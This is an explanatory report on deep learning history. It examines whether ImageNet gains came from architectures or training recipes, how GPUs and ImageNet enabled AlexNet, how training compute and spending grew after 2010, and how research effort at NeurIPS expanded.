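The 76.1 percent for ResNet-50 comes from a widely used later version of the original training recipe. The newer designs led ResNet-50 by 0.6 to 6.8 points with their earlier recipes, but when all the models used the same recipe, the best led by 1.2 points and one fell behind. SE-ResNet-50, which uses the method that won the ImageNet contest in 2017, lost all of its small lead. Much of the apparent progress in design therefore came from better training.

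This comparison favours ResNet-50, because Wightman and colleagues tuned the recipe for it. EfficientNet-B4 scored higher with its own recipe and was still 2.5 points ahead of the retrained ResNet-50. Comparing accuracy alone also leaves out improvements in efficiency. The smallest EfficientNet reached 77.0 percent with about a tenth of ResNet-50's arithmetic per photograph, though it processed only about 1.5 times as many photographs per second and took as long to train.

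The table below compares the gains from single techniques more directly. Its first four rows come from the comparisons already described. The last three show what happened when Wightman and colleagues removed or replaced one ingredient of their recipes.

| Technique | Top-1 error without | Top-1 error with | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU instead of tanh | 59.9% | 52.9% | 12% |
| Dropout | 48.6% | 42.4% | 13% |
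| Batch normalisation, with ReLU | 52.9% | 50.1% | 5% |
| Residual connections, 34 layers | 28.5% | 25.0% | 12% |
| Judging each category separately during training | 20.7% | 20.2% | 3% |
| Skipping random layers during training | 20.1% | 19.6% | 2% |
| Several altered copies of a photograph per batch | 20.4% | 20.2% | 1% |

The later techniques were several times less valuable, even in proportional terms. The smallest of these gains is not much larger than the change in accuracy from repeating the same training run with different random numbers, which was typically about 0.1 points.

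Two things exaggerate the difference. Removing one part of a carefully tuned recipe understates that part's value, because the other parts can partly make up for its absence. Wrong labels also hide some of the later progress. If they account for 12 points of the error rate, the gap narrows but remains large, since residual connections cut the remaining error by 21 percent and the best of the later techniques cut it by 6 percent.

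The pattern is consistent with researchers having largely used up the pool of easy ideas by 2016, at least for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It also fits the slowdown in the ImageNet contest after 2015. It is much weaker evidence about deep learning as a whole, because a test with a fixed network and a fixed set of photographs cannot detect ideas that help mainly in larger models or with more data.

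The transformer may be an example. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a transformer of about the same size, giving each 300 passes through the training data and a recipe tuned to it. The transformer scored only slightly higher on the standard test, 80.4 percent to 79.9, and 1.3 points higher on the newer photographs that Recht and colleagues had collected. When both networks used ResNet-50's recipe, the transformer scored lower on the standard test. A researcher who saw only that last result would have had little reason to switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

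## Could the breakthrough have come earlier without graphics processors and large datasets?

With hindsight, a network like AlexNet could probably have beaten hand-designed methods in about 2010, two years before it did. A pair of graphics cards from 2006 could have trained it in four to eight weeks, but the collection of labelled photographs it learned from did not exist until 2009, and earlier collections were probably too small. Without graphics cards, a researcher with one ordinary processor might not have been able to train the network until 2016 or later, though a company with thousands of processors could have done so much sooner.

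### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

Each neuron in a layer computes its own weighted sum of the inputs without using the result of any other neuron in that layer, so a chip can compute thousands of these sums at once. Video games need the same kind of chip because drawing a picture means repeating one calculation for every pixel.

An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few cores, each built to run varied instructions quickly. The GTX 280, an Nvidia graphics card from 2008, had 240 much simpler cores. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) explains that a graphics chip does arithmetic with transistors that a CPU would use to store recent data and control the order of instructions.

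Reading from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, though. AlexNet has a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, whose 16.8 million weights take up 67 megabytes. The GTX 280 could read about 100 gigabytes a second from its memory, so reading those weights once would take 0.67 milliseconds. Processing one photograph through this layer takes 34 million operations, which a chip running at a trillion operations a second finishes in 0.03 milliseconds, so the chip would be idle 95 percent of the time. If the program processes 128 photographs together, it still reads the weights only once, but the arithmetic takes 4.3 milliseconds, which keeps the chip busy. Graphics cards also read memory several times faster than CPUs do.

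Spreading the work over many ordinary computers was harder. Each adjustment of the weights depends on the one before, so the computers can't simply each train on a share of the examples and combine their results at the end. A graphics processor divides up the arithmetic within a single adjustment. Its main limitation is its memory size, because copying data to and from the rest of the computer is slow. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights in the processor's memory throughout training.

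*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reports that until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a graphics card for anything other than graphics had to rewrite their calculations as drawing operations. A few researchers did this for small neural networks in 2005 and gained only modest speed-ups. In 2007 Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, which let programmers write code for graphics cards in a language similar to C. By 2009 one group had convolutional networks running about a hundred times faster on a graphics card than on a CPU.

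### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the 1980s, and Hooker calls the long wait for their success the "lost decades". She attributes the delay to researchers having only CPUs, which ran neural networks badly because they spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. Graphics processors suited neural networks, but in her account this was by chance, since they were developed for video games.

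One objection is that rival methods could use the same chips. Raina and colleagues mention that Bryan Catanzaro and others had run support vector machines on graphics processors in 2008. Support vector machines still lost, so access to fast hardware can't have been enough. Neural networks seem to have gained more accuracy from extra computing power.

Whether that was luck depends on what we mean by a better idea. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, writing for the blog Computer Architecture Today, describe the view that deep learning "won fair and square" because it kept improving with more data and larger machines. They also worry that researchers now overlook ideas that would need a different kind of chip. Both can be true. A method that needed a thousand times more computing power than anyone had in 1990 was useless then but may have been the best one available in 2012, so it is hard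 to rank ideas without saying which machines they will run on.

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues directly against Hooker, though its author admits to overstating the case for effect. It holds that successful methods take principles that brains also use and adapt them to the available chips, and that physics leaves chip designers little choice about how a graphics processor works. But it also observes that graphics processors are efficient only with dense tables of numbers, so neural networks carry many weights that they don't need. This supports Hooker, because a different chip might have favoured a different kind of network.

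Engineers also adapt hardware to ideas that have already succeeded. Google designed its tensor processing unit for matrix multiplication, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes that this favours backpropagation over learning rules that are closer to biology. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make them. Such hardware can't explain AlexNet's success in 2012, because AlexNet ran on cards that Nvidia sold to gamers. It matters more for later years, when the success of neural networks led companies to build chips for them, which widened the networks' lead.

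Hooker acknowledges that nobody can be certain what would have happened with other hardware. But researchers trained large networks on graphics cards in the several years before AlexNet and recorded how long the training took, which removes some of the uncertainty.

### Large networks before AlexNet

Raina and colleagues wanted to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The published examples they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and they wanted 100 million. The table shows how long one layer took to process a million examples on a dual-core CPU and on a GTX 280 graphics card.

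| Weights in the layer | CPU | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

The well-known 70-fold speed-up from graphics processors applies only to very large layers. As the number of weights grew from 4.2 million to 45 million, the speed-up rose from 16-fold to 73-fold, mostly because the CPU's time per weight almost quadrupled, while the graphics processor's fell slightly. For networks in which each neuron takes input from only a patch of the image, the speed-up was about 10-fold.

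Intel, which makes CPUs, disputed such figures in 2010. Its researchers optimised a range of programs for both kinds of chip and found that a GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times as fast as a recent four-core CPU. The blogger mrb replied in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that Intel had chosen a card that was two years old and two generations behind. Both points are fair. Graphics cards were faster, but part of their advantage in the published comparisons came from poorly optimised CPU programs.

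Three years before AlexNet, Raina and colleagues could train a four-layer network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet had, in about a day on a graphics processor. A CPU would have needed several weeks. They measured only speed, so their paper does not show whether the larger network recognised anything better than a small one.

Cireşan and colleagues did test accuracy, using a deliberately old-fashioned network. Every neuron was connected to every neuron in the next layer, with no convolution, and the activation function was a version of tanh. They trained the network with ordinary backpropagation and no pretraining. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Before each pass through the training digits, the program slightly rotated, stretched and bent them, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

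Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights, and it misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The best earlier systems, both more complicated, had misclassified 39 and 40. A smaller version of the network, with 1.3 million weights, misclassified 49. Training the best network took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card. The card was about 40 times faster than the CPU at this task, so the same run would have taken about six months on the CPU.

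Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their network is some of the best evidence that the breakthrough depended on computing power, because it used no recent ideas. The evidence is weaker than the network's record suggests, because it classified only four more digits correctly out of 10,000 than the previous best, which could easily be chance. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) combined several such networks and again beat all earlier published results.

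### Google's cat experiment on twelve graphics cards

In 2012 Google trained a much larger network without any graphics cards. The network had over a billion weights and learned from unlabelled images taken from YouTube videos. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* describes the software Google used, which could divide one network among thousands of machines. The run took a few days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. Some of the neurons learned to respond to faces and to cats.

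In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment at Stanford with a network of 1.8 billion weights. It took a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 cards. They used twelve graphics processors in total; Hooker's figure of four is the number in each machine.

If twelve cards could replace 16,000 cores, each card replaced more than 1,300 cores, far more than the difference in speed between the chips can explain. In Coates and colleagues' tests, each card performed about 0.8 trillion operations a second, or just under 10 trillion for all twelve. If Google's run needed the same amount of arithmetic in the same time, each of its cores performed about 0.6 billion operations a second. A core in a good desktop CPU from 2009 could perform 25 billion. The gap therefore reflects the difficulty of coordinating 1,000 machines at least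 as much as the speed of graphics processors.

Coates argued in *The Hot Yet Little-Known Trend That’ll Supercharge AI* (2015) that graphics processors are faster and that a small, tightly connected system also brings economies of scale. Even the Stanford machines needed Infiniband, a very fast network connection. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending the weights of a 250-million-weight network over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while a graphics card needed only milliseconds to process each image.

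The experiment also suggests that computing power alone was not enough. To find a "cat neuron", Coates and colleagues tested how well each neuron's response separated cats from other images. Guessing would be right 64.7 percent of the time. The best neuron reached 73.0 percent for cats and 88.2 percent for faces. They then trained a larger network, with 11.2 billion weights, on 64 graphics cards for about three days, using 17 times as many card-days as AlexNet. It did worse, at 69.4 percent for cats and 86.5 percent for faces. Coates and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a combination of algorithm and network design that made good use of the extra size.

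AlexNet did far more with far less computing, but its photographs came with labels.

### Training AlexNet on older hardware

How long would AlexNet have taken on the machines of 2006? OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates its training compute in two ways. The first counts the operations:

1.2 million photographs × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷

The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 allows for backpropagation, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards. The second method starts from the two GTX 580 cards, which could each perform at most 1.58 trillion operations a second:

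2 cards × 1.58 trillion × 5.5 days (475,000 seconds) × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷

The 0.33 is the fraction of its maximum speed that a card is assumed to reach in real training. The two methods agree closely, so this figure is probably about right for AlexNet.

Dividing the same total by the speed of older chips gives the times in the table. These times assume that the older card also achieved a third of its maximum speed and that CPUs achieved 17 percent, OpenAI's usual figure. The last column is for the network that Hinton and colleagues trained with dropout shortly before AlexNet. That network took four days to train on one GTX 580, less than half of AlexNet's compute, and still beat the best hand-designed system.

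| Hardware | Maximum speed, operations per second | Time for AlexNet | Time for the earlier dropout network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 graphics card (2010) | 1,580 billion | 5.5 days on two cards | 4 days on one card |
| GeForce 8800 GTX graphics card (2006) | 346 billion | 25 days on two cards | 18 days on one card |
| Core i7-960, four-core CPU (2009) | 102 billion | 11 months | 4 months |
| Core 2 Duo at 2.66 GHz, two-core CPU (2006) | 43 billion | 2.2 years | 9 months |

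The 25-day figure is optimistic. With Nvidia's early software, a card built on the same chip as the 8800 GTX multiplied large matrices at about 120 billion operations a second. The table uses 114 billion for the whole training program, which leaves almost no allowance for less efficient steps. An overclocked GTX 580 multiplied matrices at more than twice AlexNet's average training speed. If training on the 8800 GTX had fallen below the card's matrix multiplication speed by the same proportion, AlexNet would have taken about eight weeks.

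The 8800 GTX's smaller memory would also have made training harder. It had 768 megabytes, while each of Krizhevsky's cards had three gigabytes. AlexNet's weights take up 240 megabytes, and training stores two more numbers for each weight, which brings the total to 720 megabytes. Split across two 8800 GTXs, that is 360 megabytes per card, leaving about 400 for everything else. The network would probably have fitted if the program processed fewer photographs at a time, but that would have slowed training further.

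The CPU times are rougher estimates. Raina and colleagues' results imply that their CPU ran at 7 to 28 percent of its maximum speed, if we count ten operations per weight for each example. Even at maximum speed, which no real program achieves, the Core i7 would have needed eight weeks.

However, the project required repeated training. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet, enough time for 66 consecutive runs. Those runs would take four and a half years on the 2006 cards and about 60 years on the 2009 CPU. These figures overstate the delay, because researchers can test many changes on smaller networks or buy more machines. But a graduate student with two 2006 cards would have had perhaps ten attempts a year and no particular reason to expect any of them to work.

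Even if graphics processors had never become programmable, a large company could have trained AlexNet by 2012. Sixty of the 2009 CPUs would have matched Krizhevsky's two graphics cards if they lost no time communicating, and Google had far more than sixty. If CPU speeds doubled every two years after 2009, a researcher with one CPU would have had to wait until about 2021 to match the two cards, or until 2016 with perfectly tuned software. On these assumptions, graphics cards let a student train AlexNet four to nine years earlier than a single CPU would have.

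The calculation assumes that someone in 2007 would have known what to train. AlexNet used ReLU, which dates from 2010, and dropout, which dates from 2012. It also depended on what Krizhevsky and colleagues call "a very efficient GPU implementation" of convolution, and CUDA was new in 2007. AlexNet could have run on 2006 hardware, but researchers were far from likely to develop it that early.

### Would smaller datasets have been enough?

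Someone who trained such a network in 2007 would also have had too few photographs. The PASCAL contest's training set had only 4,332 in 2008. AlexNet's 60 million weights would have come to about 14,000 per photograph, so it could have memorised the whole set without learning much about what cats or sofas look like. ImageNet had 1.2 million training photographs, which reduced the ratio to 50 weights per photograph.

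Even 1.2 million photographs were barely enough, since Hinton and colleagues' network beat the best hand-designed system only when it used dropout. With a tenth as many, the network would probably have lost that advantage.

Cireşan and colleagues made up for a shortage of data by distorting their images, and AlexNet's training also used shifted and mirrored photographs. But the technique works better for digits than for photographs. Bending a handwritten 7 produces something close to what another person might write, but mirroring a photograph of a terrier does not show what the dog looks like from behind or how other terriers differ from it.

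Before 2012, a neural network could win on small datasets such as MNIST, but a win on MNIST proved little. The best systems already classified 99.6 percent of its digits correctly, so a perfect program would have got only 39 more right. A record on digits also did not answer vision researchers' doubts about how neural networks would perform on natural photographs. Coates and colleagues also list Cireşan's 2012 networks among the top performers in visual recognition, but the ImageNet contest was what changed the field.

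Neural networks could outperform older systems on a small dataset if they had first trained on a large one. In 2013, after training on ImageNet, R-CNN beat the older systems by 12 points on the smaller PASCAL dataset. No collection of labelled photographs comparable to ImageNet existed before 2009.

Speech recognition provides a useful comparison, because it already had both its recordings and its neural approach in the 1990s. If large datasets had been the only thing missing, speech should have switched long before vision did. It switched one year earlier, four years after CUDA appeared. Computing power was probably the main obstacle in speech, whereas in vision both computing power and data were missing until the late 2000s. (In translation the text was plentiful, but early neural systems needed a lot of it.)

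A dataset like ImageNet might have been ready a little sooner, by 2007 or 2008, but few people thought it was worth building. The project needed money and patience more than new technology. Li's group paid people to label the photographs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that opened in 2005.

Suitable graphics cards were on sale by 2007, Li's group finished ImageNet in 2009, and the contest began in 2010. Hand-designed methods won the first two contests. Hardware and data can explain why AlexNet did not appear in 2005, but they are a poor explanation for why it did not appear in 2010 or 2011. The most obvious things still missing were dropout and the year of work Krizhevsky put into making a large network train well.

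## When did training compute begin to grow faster, and was that a cause or a result?

Until about 2010, the compute used to train leading AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as computer chips improved. Since then it has doubled roughly every six months. Most of the change came from developers spending more on each training run, since chips did not start improving three times as fast. The large budgets arrived after AlexNet, which needed only two gaming graphics cards. Cheap computing helped cause the first successes, which then gave companies a reason to buy much more computing.

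### The break around 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone AI systems dating back to 1952, chosen by criteria the researchers call fairly subjective. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which grew out of this dataset, includes a system if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, has over 1,000 citations, was historically important or had many users.

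Sevilla and colleagues estimated the compute of each system's final training run by the same two methods OpenAI used to estimate AlexNet's, counting the operations or multiplying the hardware's speed by the training time. They expect most estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two. To get the ranges in the table, they refitted the trend many times to random resamples of the systems, with random errors added to the compute figures.

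| Years | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 16–25 months |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0–6.2 months |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.7 months |

Over ten years, doubling every 20 months multiplies compute by 64, while doubling every six months multiplies it by a million.

Nineteen systems are very few for almost six decades, but the break doesn't depend on the exact early growth rate. Even the shortest doubling time in the early range, 17 months, is more than twice the longest in the later ranges. Errors in individual old estimates also matter little. Compute grew by about ten orders of magnitude over those decades, so a tenfold error at one end would change the doubling time by only about a tenth.

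The bias from choosing famous systems is harder to correct. A huge training run can make a system famous, and this probably happened more often after 2012, which would exaggerate the later growth. Sevilla and colleagues argue that adding obscure systems evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. However, obscure papers from the 1970s are harder to find than recent ones, so a larger sample would probably not cover the years evenly.

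The data don't show exactly when training compute began to grow faster. Moving the start of the fast period from 2010 to 2012 barely changes the fit, and compute doesn't visibly jump in either year. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, because by then several groups were training large models on graphics cards and speech researchers were beginning to use deep networks.

### Why OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months

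OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, had found much faster growth. It covered 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing program AlphaZero in December 2017. Over that time, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold. At the pace Sevilla and colleagues found, it would have grown about 2,000-fold.

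When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to their own 31 systems from the same five years, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's, so a bigger sample does not explain the difference by itself. The slower figure appears only when the later years are added. Yet growth was also fast in those years taken alone, with a doubling time of 4.5 months from December 2017 to early 2022. The combined trend is slower because the second trend line starts about 20 times lower than the first one ends. A few very large game-playing systems had pulled up the end of the first line.

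One of these was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies that its training took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. A later table from Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, over 200 times less, with no explanation for the difference. Most of AlphaGo Zero's computing went into simulated games that produced its training data, so the lower figure may leave those games out. With the lower figure, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months, close to what Sevilla and colleagues found for the whole decade.

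OpenAI also chose systems partly because they used a lot of compute for their time. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that the trend therefore describes only the best-funded projects, and may be a poor guide to the computing available to a typical talented researcher. For example, Google's researchers published the transformer nearly five years after AlexNet and trained it with only about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet, while OpenAI's trend would have implied 100,000 times as much.

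### Very large training runs from late 2015

Sevilla and colleagues prefer to explain the mismatch with two separate trends. In their account, a group of very large training runs split off in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's first AlphaGo, and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Training compute for ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months. For the large ones it doubled about every ten months (range 8 to 17 months), but this estimate is based on only 16 systems.

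The large runs came from companies willing to pay for them. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II in 2019, and $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3 in 2020. These sums don't rise over time, which makes it hard to tell a new spending trend from a few unusual projects. Sevilla and colleagues sorted the systems into two groups by intuition, then found a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

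In a 2024 update, Epoch AI instead tracked the ten systems that had used the most compute as of each date. Excluding two of the AlphaGo programs, it found that growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year, a doubling time of just under six months. It says the date and size of the slowdown depend on choices such as whether to exclude those programs.

The fast growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about a billion times AlexNet's total.

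### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. OpenAI published all three figures for several image recognition networks.

| Network | Graphics cards | Maximum speed of each card, operations per second | Days of training | Compute compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 | 1.6 trillion | 5.5 | 1 |
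| Oxford's VGG (2014) | 4 | 5.1 trillion | 15 | 18 |
| Google's Xception (2016) | 60 | 8.5 trillion | 30 | 880 |

Training compute rose 880-fold in the four years between AlexNet and Xception, doubling about every five months. The graphics cards became 5.4 times as fast, which alone would have doubled compute every 20 months. Google also used 30 times as many cards for 5.5 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster cards account for a quarter of the growth, longer training for another quarter and extra cards for half.

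Epoch AI has made a similar split for the ten largest systems at each date since 2018.

| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the chips | 1.41 times | 24 months |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 16 months |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 20 months |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | 6 months |

(The first three rates multiply to only 3.6, because Epoch does not have every figure for every system.)

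Hardware improvement alone cannot produce a six-month doubling time. Compute that doubles every six months doubles twice a year, and chips that double in speed every 24 months account for only half a doubling a year. The other one and a half must come from using more chips and running them longer, so the combined contribution of these two must double every eight months. Over a decade, faster chips alone would have raised compute 32-fold instead of a million-fold.

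More chips and longer runs mostly mean more spending, so the growth in compute can also be divided between spending and computing per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of a final training run rose about 3.1-fold a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. With compute doubling every 5.7 months, or growing 4.3-fold a year, each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, spending then accounts for about 77 percent of the growth in compute, or 58 percent if costs grew at the low end of Epoch's range.

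The split is almost the same in recent figures. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Compute is growing fivefold a year, so spending accounts for 78 percent of that growth. Epoch also reports, from a separate measure, that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023.

### Did compute or success come first?

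Training compute began to grow faster around 2010, when developers started to buy far more computing than falling prices alone would have given them. Chips did not start to improve much faster at that time, as they should have if better hardware had directly caused the change. Moore's law had held at roughly the same pace for decades, and the cost figures imply that computing per dollar kept doubling about every two years during the boom. Before 2010, training compute had grown only slightly faster than that, so the cost of a typical training run can't have risen much in half a century.

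In a 2019 addendum covering systems from 1959 onwards, OpenAI reports that AI's earlier booms and busts had little effect on the compute used in training. This is partly because much of the money in those booms went to expert systems, which follow rules written by people and need no training. Even where programs did learn, a vision researcher in 2005 had little reason to pay for a hundred times more training, because accuracy depended so heavily on hand-designed features.

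The break therefore partly reflects a change in the kind of system being trained, which makes it a result of the 2012 transition as well as a possible cause. But the switch to neural networks doesn't explain all of the later growth, since AlexNet, VGG and Xception are all convolutional networks and the compute they used still rose 880-fold.

Training compute had started to rise before AlexNet, which complicates the order of events. In Epoch AI's list, the median system used about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations in 2010 and about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ in 2012, roughly 240 times as many. These medians are only a rough guide, because they come from five and eight systems respectively and the median fell again in 2013. Much of the rise probably came from researchers moving from ordinary processors to graphics cards. That move could multiply a project's computing power by 10 or more without a larger budget, but a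 laboratory could make it only once.

AlexNet belongs to this first, cheap stage. Google was already willing to spend more, having used 1,000 machines for its cat experiment earlier in 2012. By Epoch's estimates, that run used slightly more compute than AlexNet, so money alone did not produce the breakthrough.

After AlexNet, the number of chips used for training rose in steps. OpenAI reports that most notable results used between one and eight graphics processors until 2014, then 10 to 100 until 2016. Rahman traces the next stage in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, from a Google project that used 800 graphics processors in 2016 to Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on 16,384 in 2024.

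These steps depended on new techniques that made it worthwhile to buy more computing, as well as on a willingness to pay for it. Until about 2016, splitting the training examples among more processors brought diminishing returns. According to OpenAI, researchers got past this limit by processing much larger batches of examples at once, searching automatically through many network designs, and using specialised chips with faster connections between them.

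Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown around 2018 fits this order of events. Epoch suggests that experiments in the early 2010s were small compared with the computing already available, which it calls a compute overhang. Once developers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could expand quickly using existing chips. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. If this is right, much of the computing used in the first years of the boom could have been bought earlier, but developers lacked a good reason to buy it.

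The evidence indicates that cheaper computing helped cause the 2012 breakthrough by letting a graduate student train a large network, and that compute then grew mostly in response to success. That growth contributed to further successes, which justified still larger budgets. The cycle was still visible in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though this includes the cost of running its models for customers.

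These series have a serious gap for measuring research productivity because they count only final training runs and leave out most experiments. Krizhevsky's year of work on AlexNet appears in the data as a single run of less than a week.

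## How much more research effort went into the field after 2012?

The AlexNet paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Submissions to NeurIPS grew by 7 percent a year from 2001 to 2012 and by 23 percent a year from 2012 to 2025. Most of the surge came after 2015, when the fastest years of progress in image recognition were already over. Extra researchers therefore don't explain the first breakthroughs, though they may have sustained progress afterwards. The size of the surge depends on what counts as the field. From 2013 to 2024, NeurIPS submissions rose 11-fold, while a broad count of AI papers rose only 2.5-fold.

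### Papers, attendance and investment

The table gives average growth per year. The submission counts up to 2024 come from Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*, and attendance and the 2025 submission count come from NeurIPS (2025). The investment figures are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Period | NeurIPS submissions | NeurIPS attendance | Corporate AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
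| 2001–2012 | 7% | 11% (from 2010) | |
| 2012–2015 | 10% | 32% | 32% (from 2013) |
| 2015–2019 | 38% | 36% | 42% |
| 2019–2025 | 21% | 13% | 33% |

Submissions rose from 650 in 2001 to 1,397 in 2012 and 21,575 in 2025. They have grown 15-fold since 2012, nearly as much as the 18-fold rise in chip research that Bloom and colleagues found over 43 years.

AlexNet had little immediate effect on submissions. There were 1,400 in 2011 and 1,420 in 2013, the first year authors could have known about AlexNet's win before submitting. Attendance grew sooner, more than doubling between 2012 and 2015 while submissions rose by a third. People seem to have attended to learn about neural networks before they wrote papers about them. A doctorate takes around five years, so students AlexNet drew into the field would mostly have published from 2015 onwards.

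None of these series measures effort directly. Submissions can rise because researchers write more papers each, resubmit rejected ones, or choose NeurIPS over a less prestigious outlet. The 38 percent jump between 2024 and 2025 may partly reflect AI tools that make papers quicker to write. But the 2025 count covers only the main programme, so it omits the two other tracks that NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) mentions. Attendance also depends on the venue and on whether people can take part online. In 2018 it rose by only 8 percent, while submissions rose by half.

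Investment is the least reliable guide to research. Stanford HAI's total for AI investment rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $581.7 billion in 2025, but it includes mergers and acquisitions, which made up 37 percent of the 2025 figure. Money spent on an acquisition goes to the company's previous owners and need not change the amount of research. Much of the rest pays for sales, data centres and serving customers. The total also fell by 44 percent between 2021 and 2023, while NeurIPS submissions rose by 35 percent.

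Counts of all AI papers show much slower growth. In the research chapter of its AI Index, Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 English-language AI papers in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an increase of 9 percent a year. An earlier edition, AI Index (2024), used a different database that included Chinese-language papers. It counted about 88,000 papers in 2010 and over 240,000 in 2022, also an increase of 9 percent a year.

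The broad counts include many papers that have little to do with deep learning, while the NeurIPS count misses most of the field and exaggerates growth if researchers moved there from other venues. The choice of count greatly affects estimates of research productivity, because it changes the measured growth in research input over the same years by a factor of more than four.

### Learning research before AlexNet

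Some of the growth in learning research began before 2012, mainly among people who applied it to other subjects. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, used keywords to sort about 96,000 journal articles and books into robotics, symbolic systems (programs that follow logical rules) and learning. They classed 61 percent as learning.

From 2009, the number of papers on learning grew faster than the number in the other two groups. The number published outside computer science more than doubled in seven years, and these papers came to make up just under half of all AI papers. Meanwhile, the number of AI papers in computer science journals stayed flat or fell slightly. Fields such as medicine, radiology and economics shifted towards learning. The early growth came overwhelmingly from outside the United States, and US researchers began to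 catch up only towards the end of the period.

This earlier growth was probably the wrong kind of effort to have caused the breakthrough, although it came at the right time. A radiologist who uses a neural network to read scans produces a learning paper without necessarily improving neural networks. In the Jones equation, such work adds little to the research input that raises A. The keywords also cover older kinds of neural network, and a collection of journal articles and books leaves out much of computer science, where researchers publish their main results at conferences.

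Applied research could still have helped indirectly. Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning may be both a general-purpose technology, like the electric motor, and a new method of invention, like the technique for breeding hybrid corn, which breeders could use to develop many new varieties. If so, success in one application gives people a stronger reason to improve the underlying method, and those improvements help other applications. People in many fields then have a reason to put effort into deep learning once it starts to work. Cockburn and colleagues don't trace such spillovers in their data, however.

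### The move into companies

In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company that Hinton had formed with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. The purchase moved all three of AlexNet's creators into industry and gave them access to far more computing power and more engineers, but it didn't add any researchers to the field.

Companies soon had a large presence at conferences. The 2017 NeurIPS had 84 sponsors, and papers from corporate laboratories had become normal, according to Synced (2017). In 2025, companies working alone produced 87 of the year's 95 notable AI models, universities working alone produced one, and five were joint projects, according to Stanford HAI, which uses Epoch AI's list.

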